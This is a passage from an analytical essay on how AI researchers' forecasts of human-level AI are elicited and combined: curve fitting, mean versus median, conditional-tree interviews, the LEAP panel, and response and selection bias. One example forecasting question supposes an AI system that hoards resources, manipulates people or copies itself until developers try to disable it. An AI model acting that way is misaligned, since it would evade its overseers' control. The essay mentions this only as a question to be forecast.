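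He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Neither change made much difference to the group forecast, and he writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Most of the original fits were acceptable, which probably explains much of it.

The poor fits matter more for research on overconfidence, because they distort the 10% and 90% points. The respondent with the 99.98% would look far more confident than she said she was. Analysts can avoid this by calculating widths from the stated answers, but only for the fixed-probabilities half, because many people in the fixed-years half never state a 10% or 90% date.

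A better fit also can't add information that the answers don't contain. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give the median fixed-years answers for full automation of labour, which are a 0%, 2% and 10% chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after roughly 160 years. A lognormal curve fits about equally well but reaches 50% after roughly 230 years. The 70-year difference comes entirely from the choice of curve, because her answers only cover the first 50 years.

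### From many curves to one forecast

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median instead, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. The choice can greatly change the estimated chance of early arrival, even in the raw answers. Among the half of respondents who were asked about fixed years, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

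The mean gives little weight to differences between very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, a tenth of her earlier answer, the mean only falls to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined forecast would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is attractive if the experts have good reasons for their extreme answers, but risky if they are overconfident. The method also does not work on this survey because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the combined forecast zero.

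Both the mean and the median can mislead readers about confidence. Imagine five experts who are each very sure of a different date:

| Expert | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles (years from now) |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6.25 |
| B | 8, 10, 12.5 |
| C | 16, 20, 25 |
| D | 32, 40, 50 |
| E | 64, 80, 100 |

Each member of the group has an uncertainty range of 0.45. The group's forecast is the mean of their probabilities, assuming smooth lognormal curves. After 5 years, A gives a 50% chance and the others give almost none, so the mean is 10%. After 20 years, A and B are practically certain and C is at 50%, so the mean is 50%. After 80 years, everyone but E is practically certain and E is at 50%, so the mean is 90%. The group's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 5, 20 and 80 years, which gives an uncertainty range of 3.75, more than eight times that of any member.

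The experts' five 80% ranges don't overlap, so at least four must miss the true value. If five other experts had each answered 5, 20 and 80 years, the group's three percentiles would have been the same, but none of the experts would have been overconfident.

The median, by contrast, shows how confident the individual experts are but hides their disagreement. For experts A to E, it gives 16, 20 and 25 years, which is C's forecast. Adamczewski found the same tendency in the real data, where the median always produced a more concentrated curve than the mean. He therefore recommends also showing the middle half of the individual curves as a shaded band.

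His results for 2023 show how much these decisions matter:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(He gives 2110 as the 50% date for full automation here, slightly earlier than the published 2116.) The 80% date is as late as 2843 because it is based on the mean of the respondents' forecasts. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance of full automation, the mean can't rise above about 75%, however certain everyone else is. It reaches 80% only when the sceptics' own probabilities have risen, which takes centuries.

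Adamczewski pooled the two questions because they describe nearly the same event and because a single date would stop readers from choosing the one they prefer. But the pooled date of 2073 makes an unexplained gap of about 70 years between the two original dates look like ordinary uncertainty about the future. The separate dates are more informative for someone who wants to understand what AI researchers believe.

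The real respondents were less extreme than experts A to E. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, an uncertainty range of 2.25. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle 70% of their 50% dates running from 7 to 50 years. If both spreads are roughly lognormal, disagreement between people accounts for about half of the total variance on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is crude because the three median answers need not come from the same person, but it suggests that the group curve is much wider than a typical respondent's own forecast.

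The answers also suggest some overconfidence, regardless of when HLMI arrives. The 15th percentiles of the three answers were 2, 7 and 15 years, and the 85th percentiles were 20, 50 and 100. If one group of people gave all three early answers and another gave all three late ones, their 80% ranges don't overlap, so HLMI will fall outside at least one group's range. Yet when AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

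The published graphs show a third kind of width, a narrow band around the mean curve. This band is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, although respondents disagreed as widely as before. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

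### How many are nearly certain of automation by 2100?

When Adamczewski plotted each respondent's probability of full automation of labour by 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. These clusters do not establish that the field contains a group of people who are almost certain, because nobody answered a question about 2100. The fixed-years questions in 2023 went no further than 2063 for HLMI and 2073 for full automation, and the fixed-probabilities questions went no higher than a 90% chance.

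A respondent who gives the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years puts the chance of HLMI by 2073 at 90%. A gamma curve fitted to her answers reaches about 97% by 2100, which a reader might well call near certainty. But she may also believe that HLMI has an 8% chance of never arriving, in which case her probability can't go above 92%. Her answers are compatible with any probability from 90% to 100% by 2100, and fitting any curve, even a flexible one, means choosing a value in that range.

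At least for HLMI, some of the near certainty comes from respondents' stated answers rather than from a curve. In the fixed-years half, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a 95% chance or more by 2063. The stated answers for full automation are much less confident. At most about 15% of the fixed-years respondents gave it more than a 60% chance by 2073. In the fixed-probabilities half, between 15% and 50% put their 90% date before 2100.

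This comparison suggests that the two clusters partly reflect the two forms of the question. Respondents given fixed probabilities more often end up with high values by 2100 than those given fixed years, who more often end up with low ones. The split can't be entirely artificial, because at least 15% of the fixed-probabilities group expected to wait 100 years or more for even a 10% chance. Plotting the two groups separately would show how much of the polarisation remains. But a future survey would have to ask researchers about 2100 directly to find out how many are nearly certain.

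## Interviews and long-running panels with AI experts

AI Impacts gets three numbers from each researcher and has to guess at the reasons behind them. Other projects have spent longer with AI experts, in one-hour interviews, weeks of debate or monthly surveys that run for years, and they reveal more about the reasons for experts' forecasts. They are less useful for judging whether interviews reduce overconfidence, because none of them randomly assigned AI experts to an interview or an online form and asked both groups to forecast the date of the same event.

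### One-hour interviews about warning signs

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the most detailed interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000. They did not ask directly for AI timelines, so the study is relevant here for its method.

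A conditional tree is a chain of possible events, each of which would raise or lower the expert's forecast. The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining this, then asked for the expert's current probability of extinction. They spent most of the remaining time building the tree. The expert brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, picked one with at least a 10% chance, defined it more precisely, and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened. The expert then repeated these steps for two later dates.

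The interviewers began by asking about 2030, 2050 and 2070. These dates soon proved unsuitable for experts who expected fast progress, so the interviewers let each expert propose other years. The carbon-capture interviewers had made a similar adjustment when their experts doubted that a technology would work at all. An online form would have kept the unsuitable years until somebody noticed the problem.

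The team left most of the structuring until after the interview because it thought writing exact definitions was a poor use of an expert's hour. Its question writers then turned the experts' rough ideas into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding the answer. For example, an idea about power-seeking AI became a question about whether developers would have to try to disable or destroy a system worth more than $5 million after it had hoarded resources, manipulated people or copied itself. The experts could then comment on the wording.

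The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which maps the arguments about AI risk as a network of linked claims, planned to find out which terms experts understand in the same way before asking anyone for a probability. Its researchers designed a task in which an expert sorts cards with AI terms into groups while explaining the choices aloud. They had tried it only among themselves when they described it, but it is meant to address a weakness of timeline surveys, where questions about "all tasks" and "all occupations" produced dates more than half a century apart.

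### A worked tree

A complete tree needs a forecast for every combination of answers. Four yes-or-no questions make 16 combinations, and each further question doubles the number. Only superforecasters did this part, and seven finished it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to Bayesian networks, which include conditional trees.

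A simplified version of the superforecasters' tree has two questions:

1. By 2030, does a panel of experts conclude that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost?
2. By 2050, have AI systems unintentionally killed more than a million people, with a response that experts judge ineffective?

The group's combined forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, in which case the risk would rise to 6.21%. That case contributes about 0.18 percentage points (0.0282 × 6.21%), almost a fifth of the total risk. If the two events don't both happen, the average risk is about 0.79%.

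The same arithmetic would work for a date. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system can complete a month-long software project unaided. If that happens, she puts the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, and if it doesn't, at 15%. Her answers imply an overall chance of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15%, or 36%. If she had said 20% at the start of the interview, the interviewer can ask her about the contradiction. She has also said in advance how her forecast will change, so anyone can check at the end of 2028 whether it does.

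Building a tree may itself change the forecast. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the exercise with 16 scenarios in early 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues mention two possible causes, the events of those months and the exercise of thinking through scenarios. Support theory predicts the second. With only seven people and no comparison group, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

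### Which questions are worth asking

McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would change a forecast on average. If c is the event and U is the final outcome, then

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

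D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

They then divided this by the value of learning U itself, the highest value any question could have. A question scores well only if the event has a real chance of happening and would shift the forecast.

The top question for 2030 among the superforecasters was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. One superforecaster thought this only 0.5% likely, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of this person's estimated extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scored 25% of the maximum. The average score across all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The ranking is fragile because it depends heavily on one person, but a survey that averaged everyone's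 risk estimates would not have revealed that person's reasoning.

For events up to 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Some of that advantage may come from how the team selected the questions. It chose the platform questions for their popularity, but chose most of the interview questions because they scored well in a quick first round, either with the same superforecasters or with colleagues standing in for the experts. That first round predicted the later scores poorly, so the effect of selection may be modest. A larger limitation is that nobody asked a second group of experts to suggest warning signs on an online form. The result therefore supports asking experts for warning signs, but doesn't show whether an interviewer is needed.

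### Questionnaires at conferences

Conference surveys take less time, and they let researchers approach experts in person and follow up later. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, then emailed them further questions based on their answers. Eighteen replied, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). Most of the 21 expected human-level AI in the coming decades. Emailing follow-up questions takes little effort and can replace part of an interview, but it comes too late to help people who misunderstood a question in the original survey.

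Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly selected attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete responses online. They avoided terms such as "AGI" and asked when AI could do given shares of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated the number of years until each of five scenarios had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having occurred. In the "many systems" scenarios, AI systems could do the tasks collectively, while in the "one system" scenarios a single broadly capable system had to do them.

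| Scenario | Median answers for 10%, 50% and 90% (years from 2018) | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 5, 10, 28.5 | 2.4 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 10, 25, 50 | 1.6 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15, 32.5, 60 | 1.4 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 25, 50, 99 | 1.5 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30, 50, 100 | 1.4 |

(The uncertainty ranges are calculated from the medians, which need not come from the same person.)

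If many systems can share the work, the median forecast is 25 years for AI to perform 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Requiring a single system adds 7.5 years to the median at the 90% level and nothing at the 99% level. A definition that says "nearly all tasks" is therefore ambiguous by decades, and an expert who excludes the last few per cent without saying so will give a much earlier date than one who includes them.

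The form had no "never" option. Fifteen people entered a wait of more than 5,000 years for at least one scenario, and some wrote in the comment box that they meant it would never happen. The team treated all such answers as "never" and left them out of the calculations. The form also had four questions about AI milestones that could plausibly occur within three years, and 41 of the 157 experts gave at least one of these a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Even without knowing the outcomes, this is a strong hint of overconfidence.

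Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they were also less uncertain, but this depends on how uncertainty is measured. For one system doing 99% of tasks, a regression that allows for job, region and gender implies that their medians were 54% shorter and the gap between their 10% and 90% dates was 53% narrower. Their ranges were therefore about as wide as everyone else's relative to their medians. After dividing by the median, their ranges were narrower only for some of the easier scenarios, such as many systems doing 90% of tasks, where the difference was about 16%.

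### Weeks of debate

Interviewers normally try not to argue, but two other FRI projects tested what happens when people who disagree argue with each other for much longer than an interview lasts.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast a long list of questions about threats to humanity. Some of the AI questions concerned the causes of progress, which analysts can feed into a model to calculate a date. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, set the groups' answers beside the default values in a timeline model by Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI:

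| Input | Epoch's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (powers of ten per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34%–91.4% | 6.4%–11% | 5.7%–19.5% |

Neither group's range for spending growth overlaps with Epoch's. Ten years of growth at 19.5% a year, the top of the experts' range, would multiply spending by about 6, while ten years at 34%, the bottom of Epoch's, would multiply it by almost 19. Asking for inputs exposes disagreements that arrival dates could hide, since two people may give similar dates even though one expects less spending and the other expects slower algorithmic progress. It doesn't solve the overconfidence problem, because forecasters can be overconfident about the inputs too, and narrow ranges for the inputs produce a narrow range for the date.

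The second project, in the spring of 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. FRI brought together 11 people sceptical about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

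| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two sides shrank by about a fifth, but not all of that was due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so their remaining disagreement was probably not due to misunderstanding. One of the best short-term events they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair by 2030.

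These were forecasts of risk, but the groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If this case is typical, an interviewer who presents the other side's case is unlikely to move an AI expert's median much. The collaboration is weaker evidence about the width of experts' ranges, because each person answered the main question with a single probability, which has no width to measure.

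### A panel that answers every month

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an online survey with several features of interviews. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) invited computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers whom governments might plausibly consult. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel is due to run for at least three years.

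Each round has five or six questions with detailed rules for settling the answers. The form shows background facts and past figures, and experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for most quantities. They must explain every forecast in writing. They get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on a round, or about eight minutes per question. That is longer than the students in the Amherst interviews got, and the true figure may be higher because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and they wrote over 460,000 words in three rounds. Superforecasters took 90 minutes per round and were about three times as likely to write more than 200 words. Satisficing seems less of a worry here than in a 15-minute survey, at least among those who stay on the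 panel.

The panel can still mislead experts in ways that interviews might catch. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, and it gave the latest figure as 2%. In a newer version of the source, the figure was around 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure the experts were shown. If they had reached it by multiplying that figure by nine, the newer one would have given them about 37%. They may have reasoned differently, which could be checked in their written explanations.

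Another question asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of that scenario. These are different, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while giving no chance to a majority choosing it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The team had already dropped a question about AI in schools because too many people misread it. Asking a few experts to explain their answers aloud before the survey went out could have caught both problems.

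Across all the questions with percentiles, uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts for 51%. This is close to the rough estimate for AI Impacts' respondents, although the panel asks about different things and collects a narrower range. The split can also change for more distant dates. For work hours, the within-expert share fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. Each expert's spread grew about 3.5 times between those dates, while the spread between experts grew about 4.5 times, as one would expect if experts were overconfident about the long run.

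### The panel's dates for AGI

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
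- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, in which the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. This difference could affect forecasts, since a change of wording affected AI Impacts' results.

The form first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the date if that happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and the median date was 2050. The published dates are therefore conditional, and multiplying them by 80% gives the overall chance:

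| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The year with even odds is therefore later than 2050. Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts it at about 2057. The 80% and the dates are separate medians, so no single expert necessarily holds this combination of views. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

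AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, about 15 years earlier than the panel's overall date for AGI. The panel's definition should be easier to meet in some ways, because it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a human. But it also requires AI that outperforms strong professionals, that companies sell, and that most of the panelists' colleagues would recognise as AGI. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five more years to recognise it should answer 2045. Because the definitions differ and different people answered, the 15-year gap can't be attributed to the panel's slower and more careful format.

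The panel also reports nothing below the 25th percentile, the part of the forecast that matters most for early preparation. A lognormal curve through the three conditional dates would put the 10th percentile in about 2034 or 2035, but that is a guess based on the shape of the curve. Half of all outcomes should fall outside a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so checking the panel's calibration on its nearer-term questions won't show how well experts judge a 1-in-20 chance.

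Unlike a one-off survey, the panel follows the same people, so changes in their average forecasts can't be due to new people joining. Nine months after the first round, 264 experts and superforecasters again forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants moving up by more than a level and 11% moving down by more than a level, even though everyone could read the same news. Some will have had good reasons to change their forecasts, but some of the movement is probably inconsistency from answering a vague question twice. Repeating a question after a week, when little has happened, would show how much.

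### Language models as interviewers and as stand-ins

A language model could interview experts, asking them questions and responding to their answers, or it could produce forecasts in their place. Good results in one role would be no reason to trust it in the other.

The main argument for using a language model as the interviewer is that it would cost less. McCaslin and colleagues call the labour required their method's main limitation and suggest that language models could help elicit forecasts and combine the results, though they did not try this. In the carbon-capture and student studies, interviewers achieved much of their effect through simple reactions to what people said, and a model could plausibly do the same with thousands of people. It could also follow a balanced script more reliably than a tired interviewer.

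An AI model that interviews experts and chooses its own follow-up questions may press them harder about one tail of their forecasts than the other. Human interviewers do this too, but their biases differ, so some of the errors cancel out across a study. If one model interviewed every expert, it would push all their forecasts in the same direction, and this shared bias would look like agreement among the experts. A survey team could test for this by giving half its sample the follow-up questions and the other half only the original questions, then comparing the two groups' answers at each percentile.

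The conditional-trees project offers some evidence on how well people can stand in for experts. To learn which of the 75 questions the concerned experts would find most informative without taking up their time, the team asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well to choose for them. Their choices matched the experts' own ratings only weakly. For example, both the stand-ins and the superforecasters ranked a question about AI systems independently buying more than $1 million worth of goods a year in the bottom half, but the experts ranked it second among seven questions for 2030. Only four to six experts rated each question, so the evidence is thin, but the stand-ins had talked with the experts at length and should have been good at predicting their ratings.

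A language model's information about the experts would come mainly from their writing. It might reproduce their published positions well, which could be enough for a 50% date. But an interviewer wants the considerations that the expert hasn't yet put into words, which aren't in any training data. A thousand simulated researchers would also all share one model's errors, so their opinions wouldn't be independent. FRI already uses language models in a third role, as judges that score the panel's written explanations together with people. That seems safer, since the forecasts still come from the experts.

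### The comparison that is missing

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to comparing interviews with surveys on AI timelines. They interviewed experts during the same period as their 2018 survey, using the same questions. However, their paper reports only the survey results and describes no random assignment. Even if the interviewed experts had given wider ranges, the difference could have been due to who agreed to be interviewed.

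A proper trial would be feasible. If we assume that the widths of AI experts' ranges typically differ from the average by a factor of two, a trial would need about 95 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting ranges 33% wider in interviews, as in the pooled energy studies. LEAP has enough experts for this, though 95 interviews is roughly four times as many as FRI held for its conditional trees. If the true effect were 11%, near the upper limit that the student experiment suggests before any allowance for repeated answers, each group would need about 700 experts, and no interview project with AI experts has come close to that size.

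## Whether willing experts explain the difference

Experts who agree to spend an afternoon discussing uncertainty may already be less confident than their colleagues. If so, the 33% wider ranges in the pooled energy studies could be a selection effect, caused by who took part rather than by anything the interviewers did. Nemet and colleagues call this a possible alternative explanation, but add that interviews reduce overconfidence in the results either way.

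It still matters which explanation is right. If interviewers get experts to widen their ranges, the extra hours change the forecasts. If the ranges are wider only because of who agrees to be interviewed, an analyst could send those experts a form and get the same ranges in much less time. The interviews would not have reduced anyone's overconfidence, and the sample would have lost the experts with narrow ranges, some of whom may be confident because they know more.

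### How willingness could widen the ranges

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a list of 400 experts, half with narrow uncertainty ranges of 1.0 and half with broad ones of 3.0. The team invites 100 of each kind to an interview and 100 of each kind to fill in an online form.

| | Narrow experts | Broad experts | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to each mode | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
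| Accept the interview | 10 | 50 | 2.67 |
| Accept the online form | 30 | 30 | 2.0 |

Each mode ends up with 60 participants, and the interviewed experts give ranges 33% wider on average, even though no interviewer has changed anyone's mind. Inviting experts to each mode at random wouldn't prevent this difference, because they accept or refuse after being invited. A regression that controls for employer and region, like the one in the pooled studies, wouldn't remove it either, unless willingness to participate were closely correlated with those characteristics.

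In this example, experts with broad ranges have to be five times as willing to be interviewed as those with narrow ranges, which is a strong preference. A weaker preference would be enough if experts' ranges differed more than threefold, as they did in the pooled studies.

Willingness could also work in the opposite direction. Experts who feel they have no idea when human-level AI will arrive may not want to spend three hours discussing it, while those with firm predictions may be glad to. The selection argument is therefore a hypothesis about which experts agree to take part, and it needs evidence.

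### Invited, willing, finished

An expert's answers reach the analyst only if the team invites her, she accepts, and she finishes. The mix of experts can change at each step. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences and also contacted people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The table compares their counts with those from studies in earlier sections.

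| Study | Invited | Responded | Finished or usable | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture, web | 236 | 41 | 12 | 5% |
| Amherst students, interview | 45 | 39 | 37 | 82% |
| Amherst students, online | 47 | Not reported | 34 | 72% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 406 | 203 | 164 | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | 2,652 | 524 | 296 | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues, repeat respondents | 352 | 84 | 49 | 14% |
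| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | About 2,640 | 14% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. The 45 students had already booked an interview, and the 406 conference attendees had already agreed in person to receive a link, so neither percentage includes people who refused at once. The 18,459 researchers on AI Impacts' list had published a paper and had a working email address, but they had not agreed to anything beforehand.

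The table omits the carbon-capture interviews because Baker and colleagues don't say how many experts they approached to get the 15 they interviewed. That number would have been useful, since the selection argument depends on how many experts refuse an interview.

The two carbon-capture groups probably differed before anyone accepted or refused an invitation. The team wanted to study US policy, so it looked mainly for American interviewees, whom it found through the literature and its technical advisers. For the web survey, it compiled a list of authors from leading journals and from reports such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The paper doesn't give the nationalities of the 236 people on that list, so it is unclear whether Europeans dominated the web responses because the team invited more of them or because they accepted more often.

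Advisers can quickly name knowledgeable people, but they tend to suggest people whose work they know and respect, so the resulting group may agree with each other more than the field does. This risk seems greater for AI timelines than for carbon capture, because researchers who expect human-level AI soon are likely to know others who expect the same. For its debate between sceptics and concerned participants, the Forecasting Research Institute chose people for their opinions. This suited the debate's purpose, but it means the 22 participants can't represent AI experts in general.

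Dropout is an easily overlooked source of bias. Of the 41 people who replied to the carbon-capture web survey, 29 never finished it. If those who gave up were the ones who found it hard to name percentiles, the remaining 12 would have been unusually sure of themselves, and the online ranges would look too narrow. An interviewer can help a hesitant expert through the questions, so the choice between an interview and a web survey can affect who finishes as well as what they answer. Randomly assigning experts to the two formats doesn't remove this bias on its own.

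Only 5% of those invited to respond online finished, so the web respondents may have been just as unusual as the interviewees. That could explain why the two groups gave about equally wide ranges for the mature technologies. The simpler explanation is that neither the interviews nor the experts' willingness made much difference.

### Students who did not choose their mode

In the Amherst experiment, Baker and colleagues recruited students through posters, newsletters and emails, then assigned them to an interview or the online form. Everyone who completed either one received a $30 gift voucher. A student who disliked interviews could drop out but could not switch to the form. The interviewed students gave ranges no wider than those from students who used the form.

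The drop-out rate was somewhat lower for interviews. Of the students who booked an interview, 87% attended, while 72% of those who received the online link finished. The true difference may be smaller, because the 87% excludes any students assigned to an interview who never booked one.

The absence of the 13 students who didn't finish online could hide an effect of interviewing if they would have given very narrow ranges, but it is unlikely to have hidden a gap as large as the 33% in the pooled studies. The online students who finished had an average uncertainty range of 0.86. If the other 13 had given ranges of zero width, the online average would have been 0.86 × 34/47, or 0.62, and the interviewed students' average of 0.82 would have been 32% higher. If, more plausibly, the missing students' ranges had been half as wide as the others', the difference would have been 11%. Both figures give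 every student equal weight and assume that the students who missed their interviews were like those who attended.

This is what we would expect if selection explained the gap in the pooled studies. The gap appeared when experts could accept or refuse a particular mode, but not when students volunteered before knowing which mode they would get. The result doesn't prove that selection was the cause, though, because the pooled gap could also come from Harvard's questionnaires, and the students had easy questions and short interviews.

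The carbon-capture pair is weak evidence against selection as the explanation. Those experts were also free to refuse, so if willingness to be interviewed strongly predicted broad ranges, the interviewed group should have given wider ranges. However, 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the experts compared in the table above were recruited in very different ways.

### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

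AI Impacts tried to keep interest in the topic from affecting who answered its 2023 survey. It described the subject in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50, and sent at least four reminders. But the emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers, so curious recipients could still find out what the survey was about.

The response rate was 15%, which Grace and colleagues consider typical for a large expert survey. They cite a median of 26% across 199 surveys and about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A normal response rate is not evidence that the respondents are representative, since respondents to other surveys may be unrepresentative too.

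Their comparison of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, based on public information, is more useful. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia. Apart from region, these characteristics had little connection with respondents' forecasts. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did.

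We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that half the researchers on the list were in Asia and that all of them had studied there. They would make up about 42% of the respondents instead of 50%, which would make the average forecast about 0.9 years too late (0.08 × 11). That is much smaller than the 17-year difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings.

This correction assumes that the people in each group who didn't respond hold the same views as those who did. This is most doubtful in industry, where some researchers may refuse because they work on unreleased systems and can't discuss them. Their colleagues who do respond may know less about what is coming, and citation counts and job titles wouldn't show that difference.

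Dropout was a minor problem in this survey. About 95% of respondents finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions, some of them because a technical error had removed questions from part of the sample. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude all 214 from the forecasts. If others skipped the questions because they felt too uncertain to answer, the remaining forecasts would look overconfident.

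The 2019 respondents were less cited than the non-respondents and more likely to work in academia, but Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of serious response bias. Among the people they recontacted from 2016, only 14% of respondents had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of non-respondents. In the new sample, researchers who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates, so the repeat group's forecasts may be somewhat late. The difference was no longer significant once the team controlled for other characteristics.

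### Interest in advanced AI

A more serious worry is that the people who care most about advanced AI are the most likely to respond. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Even if all of them had responded because of their interest and had forecast its arrival 20 years sooner than everyone else, they would have made the average forecast only about a year and a half earlier. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that people with a strong ideological stake did not dominate the survey.

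More moderate interest is harder to assess. One table in the preprint counts 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 621 who had thought about them a little or very little. In the same table, 71% of the more interested group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But a different table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 71% figure, so the counts may be wrong too. Even if they are right, nobody asked the non-respondents how interested they were.

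The evidence is clearer that forecasts depend on whom researchers invite. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012, and the groups from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the earliest dates. Those groups supplied more than 40% of the 170 responses, so they strongly influenced the published median of 2040.

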